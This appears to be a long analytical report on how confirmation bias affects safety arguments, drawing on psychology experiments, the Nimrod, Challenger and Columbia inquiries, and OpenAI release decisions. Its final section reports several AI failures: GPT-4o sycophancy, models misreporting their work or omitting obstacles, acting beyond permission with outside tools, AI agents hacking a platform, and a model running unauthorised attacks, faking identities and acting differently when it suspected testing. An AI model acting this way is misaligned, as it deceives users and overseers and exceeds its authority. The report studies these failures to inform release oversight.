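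Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists despite Intervention*, studied something closer to professional judgement. Law students were randomly assigned a side to represent in a classroom argument, and within 40 minutes their predictions were biased toward that side. Reminding them that prediction requires a more neutral perspective than advocacy did not reduce the bias. Babcock and colleagues also found that telling litigants about the bias did not help. These results make it doubtful that an instruction to "be objective" at the top of a safety-case template would reduce bias much.

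### Naming a suspect, then doubting it

In the lawsuit experiments, the researchers told people which side to argue. O'Brien (2009), in *A Recipe for Bias*, let people choose their own conclusion but told some of them they would have to persuade others of it. Their position is perhaps closer to that of an engineer who is free to find a problem but whose managers will judge the document by how convincing it is.

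The participants read a homicide file that included reports from 22 witnesses. The early evidence pointed to Bill Briggs, whom the victim had fired and who had no alibi. Later evidence was mixed. Police found a gun of the right calibre in Briggs's flat, but learned that the shooting had probably happened an hour later than they had thought, which made an identification of Briggs near the scene less relevant. The victim's nephew turned out to have a gambling problem and a large inheritance coming.

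In the first study, with 123 students, O'Brien told one group that other people would rate how persuasive their argument was. Compared with a control group, these students read ambiguous evidence as pointing more strongly to Briggs and suggested more lines of inquiry about him. They also adjusted their opinions on general matters, such as the value of line-up identifications, to fit the theory that Briggs was guilty. In a second study, with 96 paid participants and a $50 prize, people who expected to have to persuade others again found the case against Briggs more compelling.

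The suggested lines of inquiry matter most for safety cases, because someone else can reread a log that the author misread, but if the author never ordered a test, there are no results to read.

O'Brien also told some students that an expert would compare their methods with the correct procedure, and others that their conclusions would be checked against the real verdict. Neither group differed from the controls. This was surprising because earlier research had found that holding people accountable for their procedure reduces bias. O'Brien suspects that the threat was too mild, since the students faced only a chat with an undergraduate assistant. A company that wants fair documents might still do better to judge authors on their method than on whether they convinced the executives, but these results don't show that.

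Everyone in O'Brien's first study had to name a suspect halfway through, so the study can't show what effect naming one has. *The Butler Did It, of Course!*, an Overcoming Bias blog post, describes related experiments by O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth. Almost everyone named the obvious suspect at the halfway point and still tended to suspect that person after a stronger suspect appeared. In a second experiment, coming up with reasons why their suspect might be innocent reduced participants' bias.

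That agrees with what happened when litigants listed the weaknesses in their own cases. Babcock and colleagues also cite older studies in which people became less overconfident after listing arguments against their own predictions. In each case people had to produce specific reasons; being told to be careful was not enough.

However, less bias does not guarantee more accurate answers. In *What happened and what proves you wrong*, Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026) tested brief instructions to reconstruct events and look for evidence that could disprove a theory. They saw signs of more objective reasoning but left to future research whether investigators would reach more accurate outcomes. A tester told to doubt a correct result might just become less confident in it.

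### An experiment on safety cases

Hobbs's experiment, the only one of these about safety cases, tested whether the notation in which engineers write an argument influences its structure. If a notation has no symbol for an objection, for example, an author may be less likely to include one.

But structure is only an indirect measure of confirmation bias, because two engineers could draw very different trees and both leave out the fortieth network. Comparing notations also can't show whether people who write safety cases are more biased than people who follow a checklist or write a risk report, which is what Leveson and the defenders of safety cases disagree about.

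Researchers could test this more directly by giving several dozen engineers the same test logs with a few planted anomalies. They would ask some of the engineers to argue that the system is safe, others to argue that it is unsafe, and the rest to report what they found. Then they would count how many of the anomalies appeared in each engineer's one-page summary and how many the engineer had answered. The third group would provide a baseline, because everyone leaves things out of a one-page summary. This experiment would measure suppression, whereas the studies of litigants and detectives mostly measured beliefs.

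### Why one-sided reasoning might still work

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in 2011 that people reason mainly to convince others and to judge whether other people's arguments should convince them. On this view, it is natural and even efficient for people to look for arguments for their own side and leave the objections to someone who disagrees. They point to the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle that few people solve alone but that groups solve much more often after discussing it.

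If they are right, an author who argues only for release isn't a problem as long as somebody else argues just as hard against it. This fits Wilkinson's defence of offshore safety cases, where a regulator challenges whatever the operator submits. It also suggests that training authors to be neutral may be less useful than finding them an opponent.

Arguing with an opponent only helps if the opponent can see the evidence, though. Both sides in the mock lawsuits read the same 27 pages, but the author of a safety case may have logs that nobody on the other side has read, and the other side can't raise results it doesn't know about. The puzzle is also unusually well suited to discussion, because a person who finds the answer can show the others why it is right, which nobody can do for a claim that two weeks of testing was long enough.

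The mock lawsuits are mildly discouraging. Nine of the 26 pairs who made no lists failed to agree, even though they had opposed sides, the same file and mounting legal fees. But those students were bargaining over money, and Mercier and Sperber's argument is most plausible for people who disagree but share an interest in getting the right answer. A separate question is whether an appointed devil's advocate can replace a colleague who really disagrees.

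### From mock trials to release decisions

Most of the participants were students, so the results may not apply to experienced professionals. Babcock and colleagues reply that experienced trial lawyers and the people who negotiate teachers' contracts may have the same bias, and Melnikoff and Strohminger's lawyers did. Babcock and colleagues also doubt that experience would remove the bias. A litigant would have to do worse than expected in court many times to notice a pattern, and even then might blame the judges. People who write safety cases for oil platforms get even less feedback, since an unsafe platform can run for years without an accident. AI developers may learn faster about some claims, such as whether users can get past a filter.

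Working longer probably doesn't reduce the bias much either. Spamann cites a 2012 study by Eigen and Listokin in which a similar bias remained after people worked for a median of more than 30 hours over several weeks. That is much closer than a 40-minute class to the time an engineer might spend on a safety case.

The tasks differ from real ones in other ways. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, object that most experiments on confirmation bias give people only a few items of evidence in an abstract task, unlike the complex analysis that investigators or intelligence staff do. This objection applies less to O'Brien's homicide file or the 27 pages of testimony than to the space-bar task. But even O'Brien's participants could not interview a witness again and could only choose what they would like the police to do next.

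An AI tester can fix the weak password and run the fortieth network another 20 times. That should limit the bias, because a clear result leaves less to interpret. Holyoak and Simon deliberately wrote a case that could go either way, so people had to rely mostly on judgement. The experiments therefore probably apply better to claims that require judgement, such as "the tests drew out the most that the model can do", than to whether the model broke into a particular network. Much of the argument for releasing an AI model rests on claims that require judgement.

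Colleagues could weaken the bias or strengthen it. If some of them think the model is not ready and can say so, they may supply the opposition that Mercier and Sperber have in mind. If the whole team has spent months working towards the same release, its members are more like several plaintiffs reading the file together. We can't tell from the experiments on individuals which is more common. Those experiments also had no release date, and a prize of $10 or a few points on a grade is a poor substitute. A deadline might strengthen the bias, or it might mainly leave people too little time to check anything.

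Reading evidence generously is also very different from leaving it out. Some evidence suggests, though, that bias can affect the original record. In a 1954 study by Hastorf and Cantril, which Babcock and colleagues describe, students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched a rough football game between their universities and counted the fouls. For each team, the opposing students counted more fouls than the team's own supporters did. A tester deciding what to log does a similar job, but usually has a more exact definition of what counts.

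An author who has to show that a model is safe will probably read ambiguous results too favourably, and professional training and good intentions will not reliably prevent this. It is much less certain how often this bias leads authors to leave a finding out of the document. An engineer can privately play down an anomaly and still report it in full, particularly if the template has a box for it and a colleague has seen the log.

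## What did accident inquiries find in earlier safety arguments?

Accident investigators can sometimes show whether biased engineers left findings out of real documents, because they can compare the finished argument with the records behind it and question the people who wrote it. Experiments with mock lawyers and detectives can't show this. The most useful inquiry here is the one into the Nimrod, an RAF patrol aircraft, because its formal safety case was finished only 18 months before one of the fleet exploded. NASA's managers also relied on arguments that the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia were safe to fly, although neither shuttle had a formal safety case.

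### Fuel and a hot pipe

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out why. Most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could study it, but they had photographs and the aircraft's recording equipment. In *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* (2009), he concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and collected in a compartment beside a fuel tank, where a hot-air duct ignited it.

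The danger built up through three changes to the design. The manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969, added a cooling system that used the same hot air in about 1979, and installed permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. Haddon-Cave put the temperature of the pipes at 400 degrees in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The crew could not reach the compartment, and it had no automatic fire suppression.

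Fuel leaks on Nimrods in the 1970s and 1980s had been warnings, as had the rupture of a hot-air duct on another of the aircraft in November 2004. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

### How the Nimrod safety case was compiled

Rules introduced in September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for British military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun the year before. BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that built the aircraft, listed and assessed the hazards in the first two phases. A project team at the Ministry of Defence then dealt with the remaining hazards. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the Nimrod review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

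The risk of fire around the hot duct did get into the safety case, as hazard H73, but BAE never assessed it properly. The company left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many of them with only a vague recommendation for further work. (H73 had both labels, so the two groups overlap and do not add up to 70%.)

BAE handed over its work at meetings in 2004, one of which was a PowerPoint session. Haddon-Cave found that the company gave the ministry and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified.

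The customer could have found out more from the reports, but the ministry's team did not read them carefully and had put a relatively junior person in charge without proper supervision. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports.

The ministry's team then rated H73 "Tolerable", on what Haddon-Cave called a "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic basis". The team had recorded an answer to the hazard without properly checking whether it was right.

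Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at RAF Kinloss, its home base, helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. These crews and maintainers knew the most about how the aircraft behaved in practice, so they were the obvious people to challenge a rating of "Tolerable".

### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave thought one assumption had undermined the whole process. The people involved believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

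Thirty years of flying was some evidence of safety, but weaker than it looked. A flight in 1975 gave no evidence about what happens when fuel overflows during mid-air refuelling. The RAF also used the fleet much more heavily from the late 1990s, in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, while the aircraft grew older and harder to maintain. The relevant record was therefore much shorter than 30 years, and it included the 2004 duct rupture.

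It is less clear how much of this the safety case itself caused. In the 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave listed a dozen faults of military safety cases in general. One is that they argue that an aircraft is safe instead of examining why it might not be, and so become "self-fulfilling prophesies". This closely resembles Leveson's criticism. It also fits the Nimrod, whose safety case gave officials a signed document where before they had only an assumption.

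The contrary evidence survived the drafting. BAE's engineers recorded the hazard, but their company obscured how much work was left, and two sets of readers failed to read what the engineers had written. Someone at the ministry finally dismissed the hazard without good grounds. People had also believed the aircraft was safe before the document was written. The dangerous pipework had been in the aircraft for decades before any rule required a safety case, so the earlier approval system had missed it too. On balance, the safety case mostly failed to prevent the loss of this evidence, though it probably made people more confident.

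Cost cutting and reorganisation may have mattered as much as the form of the argument. During those years the defence logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years and was repeatedly reorganised. Haddon-Cave blamed these changes for distracting people from airworthiness. The same overstretched offices would have handled a checklist, so using one instead of a safety argument might not have helped.

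Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he still called "invaluable" in 2017. He recommended that the military write them itself, keep them short and give crews and mechanics a major role. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" to emphasise that their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. Greenblatt's proposal that AI companies write risk reports rests on a similar idea. The military doesn't seem to have adopted the name "Risk Cases", since *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual from the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator set up after the review, still refers to "Air System Safety Cases". Hawkins notes that the review also found that engineers had little practical guidance on how to construct a safety case.

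### The paperwork for Challenger

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in sections, and a pair of rubber O-rings in each joint kept hot gas from escaping. Rubber stiffens in the cold. On 28 January 1986, after a freezing night in Florida, gas burned through a joint soon after launch. Challenger broke up and its crew of seven died.

NASA had an elaborate procedure for arguing that a shuttle was ready to fly. Contractors certified their parts in writing, and managers at successively higher levels reviewed and endorsed the certificates. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) went through several inches of this paperwork for Challenger's last flight and found no mention of the O-ring problem.

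The people closest to the boosters knew about the problem with the O-ring seal. Since December 1982 NASA had classed the seal as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after engineers found that a primary seal had failed on an earlier flight, the joint became a formal constraint on launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The two most senior officials in the launch decision, Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers.

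One reason was how the booster project classified O-ring erosion. Aldrich testified that NASA required its projects to log every flight anomaly and submit it for review, but that the booster project did not count the erosion as an anomaly, so it had no log entry to submit. The readiness paperwork failed to prevent this loss of information but didn't cause it, because the information was lost before anyone drafted a certificate. The Presidential Commission also found that as the joint problems became more numerous and severe, NASA played them down in briefings and reports to management.

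### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, heard that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F. That evening they advised NASA by telephone not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, described what the company had found after that earlier flight. Gas had blown past the first O-ring and turned the grease behind it jet black around almost a third of the joint. Someone on the line replied that there had also been soot after a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly said the colder flight had been much worse. When NASA's managers asked him to quantify his concern, he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get data on how O-rings behave in the cold.

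Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the old ones, and that NASA might have to wait until April to launch. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he later explained that he meant some of the data and Thiokol's interpretation of it. He also said he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

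Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again, with photographs and a sketch, until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, then told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, who had presented the recommendation against launching, joined three other managers in reversing it.

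The managers did have reasons. In tests, an O-ring had still sealed with a cut three times as deep as the worst erosion on any flight. They also expected the second O-ring to hold if the first did not.

The first reason answered part of the objection, although Mulloy testified that the damage tests had taken place at ordinary temperatures. The second was much weaker. Boisjoly had shown a chart explaining that the second ring was dependable only for the first 0.17 seconds after ignition, before pressure pulled the metal parts of the joint away from it. He feared that cold would slow the first ring so much that it would not seal within that time. The managers assumed that the rings would seal in time, which was the point in dispute. They also relied on the second ring as a backup, even though NASA's own classification had ruled this out in 1982.

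The managers put their reasons on a single page, which Thiokol faxed to NASA. The page gave most of the technical facts, including that the O-rings would be 20 degrees colder than on the January 1985 flight and that more gas might get past the first O-ring. But it presented the argument for launching as an "engineering assessment" and left out that the engineers had opposed the launch. Boisjoly testified that nobody had asked for his input or polled him.

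The engineers' objection went no further. When a NASA manager asked everyone on the call whether they disagreed with the new recommendation, nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing in person with Mulloy and Mulloy's boss. They told him that it was not his concern but that they would pass on his points. Around midnight Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to warn him of rough seas in the booster recovery area. He didn't mention the O-rings, because he considered the matter settled at his own level.

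At five the next morning Mulloy told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it. Lucas testified that he didn't pass the concern on because he had seen the fax signed by a Thiokol manager. This is the clearest example in the three accidents of a written argument helping to suppress dissent, because the fax made an unresolved disagreement look resolved. But the managers had changed their minds before they drafted it. The Presidential Commission concluded that they changed their minds to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that NASA's remarks had influenced him much. Lund attributed the change to the company having to prove the motor would fail, which it couldn't do.

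### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers' theory was right but their charts were wrong. Their slides gave temperatures for two flights with soot, at 53°F and 75°F. Nobody can tell from two such flights whether cold matters, and the slides did not compare them with the flights that came back undamaged, all of which the commission later counted.

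| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights with O-ring damage | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

If damage had nothing to do with temperature, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be only about 1 in 300. In the earlier example of ten tests, leaving out the worrying results made a model look safe. The results left out with Challenger were reassuring ones, from flights without damage. Those flights had all been warm, so omitting them made the cold look harmless.

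Tufte concluded that nobody would have dared to launch after seeing such data in one clear plot. In 2002, the philosopher Wade Robison led a published reply, written with Boisjoly and two others. They said that the engineers did not have all the temperatures that night, and that Tufte's plot mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures. They also objected that he combined different kinds of damage into one score, when the engineers were mainly worried about gas blowing past the seal. They thought it unfair to blame the launch on the people who had tried to stop it.

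The sequence of events partly supports the critics. The charts were poor, but they had persuaded Lund, who then changed his position without seeing any new evidence that cold was safe. But NASA's managers had used the soot from the 75°F flight to argue that temperature wasn't the cause. The table would have countered that argument and made it much harder to call the data inconclusive. We can't know whether that would have been enough.

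The table is also easier to draw for someone who knows how the flight ended, because they know to plot temperature and can choose a convenient place to divide the flights. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley fitted a model to the data from before the accident and estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F. This figure is alarming, but it required extrapolating 22 degrees below the coldest flight on record.

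### Columbia

A large piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003 and hit the left wing. The shuttle stayed in orbit for 16 days. On its return, hot gas entered the wing through the damage, and all seven crew members died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that managers had persuaded themselves before the flight not to worry about foam. A piece from the same part of the tank had struck a booster the previous October. NASA did not class this as an in-flight anomaly and cleared the next shuttle to fly, partly because foam had never endangered one. Linda Ham, who chaired the management team for Columbia's mission, wrote in an e-mail during the flight that this rationale "was lousy then and still is". The Nimrod's defenders had reasoned in much the same way, citing 30 years without a crash.

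Engineers studying film of the launch could see the foam hit the wing but not what damage it had done. The board counted three requests for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, which the military might have been able to take. Some went through engineering managers rather than the mission's chain of command. Ham asked who had a formal requirement for the pictures and found nobody who did. NASA withdrew the request on 22 January. Rodney Rocha, an engineer who had asked for the pictures, drafted an e-mail describing the decision as "bordering on irresponsible" and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it.

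The engineers had to rely on calculations instead, and presented their results on 24 January. They wrote in the title of one slide, about the heat-resistant tiles, that test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that their model probably overstated the damage. They noted near the bottom, in smaller type, that the piece of foam that hit Columbia had a volume of about 1,920 cubic inches, which was 640 times the 3 cubic inches of the pieces used to check the model. A manager then summarised the briefing aloud to Ham's team and conveyed even less of the uncertainty.

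The board printed an analysis in which Tufte criticised the slide's layers of bullet points. The board also complained that NASA was using briefing slides in place of technical papers. The slide is a good example of a caveat that was included but had no effect. The people who wrote it had no obvious wish to hide anything. They had concluded that the foam was probably not a danger to the crew, and they put that conclusion in the title.

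The more serious loss was the request for pictures of the shuttle. NASA withdrew it two days before the engineers showed the slide, so the way they wrote up their analysis can't have caused the withdrawal. The board found that the engineers were in the unusual position of having to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. They could not do that without pictures, and managers would not request any without proof that they were needed. A better slide might still have led someone to ask again. The board thought that sending another shuttle to rescue the crew would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early enough.

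### Hindsight and the flights that landed

Accident investigators judge warnings already knowing which one came true. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out judge that outcome to have been more likely beforehand, and don't notice that the knowledge has influenced them. Witnesses have the same problem, and they also have reputations to protect. A few weeks after seven people died on Challenger, its launch director testified that he wouldn't have launched if he had known about the recommendation not to launch below 53°F. He may well have been right, but he was judging the decision after learning its outcome.

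On the morning of Challenger's last launch, people were worried about ice as well as the O-rings. Ice covered much of the launch tower, and Rockwell, which built the orbiter, feared that pieces would hit the heat-resistant tiles. The president of Rockwell's shuttle division told his managers at the site to make sure NASA knew that Rockwell thought it unsafe to launch. But the managers told NASA that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". NASA's director of shuttle engineering did not take this as a no. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, asked NASA's own engineers, who had calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter, and went ahead with the launch.

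The Presidential Commission found this decision questionable too, but concluded that the ice had played no part in the accident. NASA had launched that morning despite two warnings, one of which was right. If the O-rings had held, few people outside the programme would have heard of either warning.

Accident inquiries can't tell us how often an overruled warning turns out to be correct. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 launches and has ten accidents, and inquiries find that managers had overruled a warning before nine of them. If engineers had warned against only 100 of the launches, this finding is damning, because 9% of those launches ended in an accident, compared with about 0.1% of the others. But if they had warned against 900, the accident rate is 1% with or without a warning, so the warnings contained no information. The ten inquiries would report the same findings in both cases. Mulloy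 told the commission that his colleagues settled many problems at their own level without telling Aldrich, so the failure to report upwards in January 1986, which looks extraordinary, also happened before flights that landed safely.

Past success is hard to interpret. A shuttle with a 1 in 20 chance of being lost on each flight would still get through 24 flights about 29% of the time, so the 24 successes Mulloy cited were compatible with a very dangerous vehicle.

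The same selection affects the evidence on safety cases. When an engineer writing one finds a dangerous pipe and moves it, no aircraft is lost, so no judge reviews the safety case. White's example of an emergency door release, where the author of a safety case abandoned the original conclusion, is known only because White mentioned it on a mailing list. The loss of the Nimrod shows that a safety case can fail badly even in a professional organisation with an independent adviser. Researchers would need a sample of systems chosen without regard to whether they later had an accident to find out whether safety cases fail more often than checklists.

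Inquiries are also arguments, and their writers must choose what to leave out. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who spent years studying the Challenger records, initially expected to find that managers had broken the rules. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that they had mostly followed the rules, and that a series of small decisions had made a damaged O-ring seem normal. Her account and the commission's draw on much of the same testimony.

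The Nimrod review also has critics. BAE responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, an online critique, accuses Haddon-Cave of dating the decline in airworthiness from 1998 and disregarding audits that reported failures earlier. The critique is partisan and its charge is hard to check, but if it is right, the best-known inquiry into a bad safety case also left out contrary evidence.

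## Has an AI company released a model against its testers' warnings?

OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT despite doubts among its own testers, then withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's own account, explains both decisions with unusual frankness. Outsiders mostly have to rely on what an AI company publishes to learn why it released a model, whereas Haddon-Cave could question witnesses and read the files behind the Nimrod's safety case.

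### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had released five major updates to it in about a year, mostly changing its personality and helpfulness. For each update, the company tests many small changes separately, combines them into one model and tests that model before launch.

One of the changes in April 2025 was a new reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and the other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. The updated model flattered people, but it also fuelled their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse.

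Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. The results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which the company informally calls a "vibe check", and some said the model "felt" slightly off.

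During hands-on testing, these testers did not explicitly raise sycophancy, the fault that later appeared, though people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. Some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few subjective impressions. It launched the update because users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

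### Why the numbers won

A complaint that a model feels off suggests that the tests may have missed something, but it doesn't show what they missed or contradict any particular claim about the model. It is closest to what Hawkins calls an undercutting challenge. Roger Boisjoly had a similar problem before the Challenger launch, when he couldn't quantify his concern.

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly dealt with malicious users. The company used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. A tester with a vague worry therefore had no score to support it and no rule that would stop the launch.

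The A/B test measured users' approval through thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. A sycophantic model should do well on all of these, and OpenAI had trained the update partly on the same kind of clicks, so the good result was hardly surprising. It must still have looked like a good reply to the testers, since ordinary users had tried the model and liked it.

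Suppose, for illustration, that an update has a 10% chance of being badly sycophantic, which is odds of 1 to 9. If testers are twice as likely to say that an update feels off when it is badly sycophantic, their complaint raises the odds to 2 to 9, or 18%. Then the A/B test goes well. Someone who thinks a good result is half as likely for a sycophantic model will halve the odds and return to 10%, canceling the effect of the testers' complaint. But if users enjoy flattery, a good result might be 1.5 times more likely for a sycophantic model. In that case, the result should add to the testers' concern, raising the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%.

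OpenAI could have asked the testers which conversations had felt wrong and looked for a pattern. If it suspected sycophancy, it could have given the old and new versions the same few hundred messages from users with bad plans and counted how often each version encouraged those plans. The company's account mentions no such follow-up. The people making the decision discussed the testers' doubt but seem to have overruled it without finding out what it was about. This is a mild case of suppression. Nobody hid the doubt, but it did not count in the decision, even though the A/B test had not answered it.

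The decision may have been less careless than it sounds. OpenAI wrote its account after the update had failed, when it was easy to see that the testers had been "hinting at something important". The account doesn't give the number of testers who had doubts, or how often testers had raised similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI could learn how informative such complaints are by recording them with dates and comparing them with what happened after each release.

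It would also be hard to blame this release on the writing of a safety argument. OpenAI publishes system cards for big launches, but it expected this update to be so subtle that it did not proactively announce it, and its account mentions no written case for release. OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts because of a few good test results, and it did not need a structured safety argument to do so.

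### The rollback and OpenAI's promises

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

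In its account, published on 2 May, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It also promised to let volunteers try some models before release, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to block launches because of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests looked good.

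The last promise matters most for vague warnings. A sycophancy test will catch the fault OpenAI now knows about, but there may be no test for the next one. This promise is also the hardest to keep, because someone will have to delay a launch without being able to say exactly what is wrong.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Wall Street Journal, 28 September 2026) reported that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026).

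Jain named two faults, both regressions from the previous model. GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, likewise reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on each problem.

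The researchers could be this specific because OpenAI already had tests for similar behaviour. Earlier in 2026, its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was allowed to act on. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, it reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users, for example about coding work or a broken search tool. Jain's two complaints probably came from these tests or similar ones. Because the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 0%, even a modest number of violations would have been easy to notice.

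NPR wrote that OpenAI was "delaying" the model, while Zeff wrote that it was "scrapping" the release. Both descriptions are partly right. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 from the same base model, so it gave up this version but not the underlying work. The decision also did not cover every model labeled 6.1, since OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra in October.

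Like the sycophancy account, this story comes mainly from OpenAI. The company had more reason to tell this one, because it makes OpenAI look responsible. Jackson expected some people to dismiss the announcement as a way to attract interest, but doubted this explanation, partly because talk of unsafe models seemed to be upsetting investors. OpenAI was also giving up a launch planned for the following days or weeks. The concerns were therefore probably real, though outsiders would need the test results to judge how serious they were.

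### What a matching test can miss

On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision on GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute published a report on GPT-6 Astra, a model that was already public. According to Jackson, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than OpenAI's earlier models did. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

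This is hard to reconcile with a score of 0% for going beyond its authorised target. The institute's simulations may have covered situations that OpenAI's test did not. GPT-6 Astra also often seemed to realise it was in a simulation, so it may behave differently in real use. The institute's Robert Kirk still found the attacks concerning, because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it even attacked targets it had described as real. At the very least, the 0% shouldn't have reassured anyone about unauthorised attacks in general. The institute had contributed an evaluation to the model's original system card, but nothing in Jackson's account suggests that it advised OpenAI against the release.

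A bad result on a matching test doesn't always stop a release either. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the system card's finding that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This resembles the first of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1.

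OpenAI disclosed this finding in the highlights of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which also has a section on "Blocker Deception". The regression may also have been smaller than the one in GPT-6.1, which had a second fault. But a reader can't tell how much dishonesty OpenAI will accept without knowing what threshold it set in September and whether it used the same one in November. Mowshowitz, who already considered GPT-6 Astra "pretty misaligned", thinks similarity to it is bad news because tests become more misleading as models improve.

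### Comparing the two decisions

| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The model "felt" slightly off | Less honest about its actions and more likely to exceed its permission than its predecessor |
| Matching test before the decision | None for sycophancy | Tests of honesty and of staying within authorised limits |
| Cost of waiting | Users keep the existing GPT-4o a little longer | OpenAI misses a planned October launch |
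| Decision | Release, then withdrawal within days | No release |

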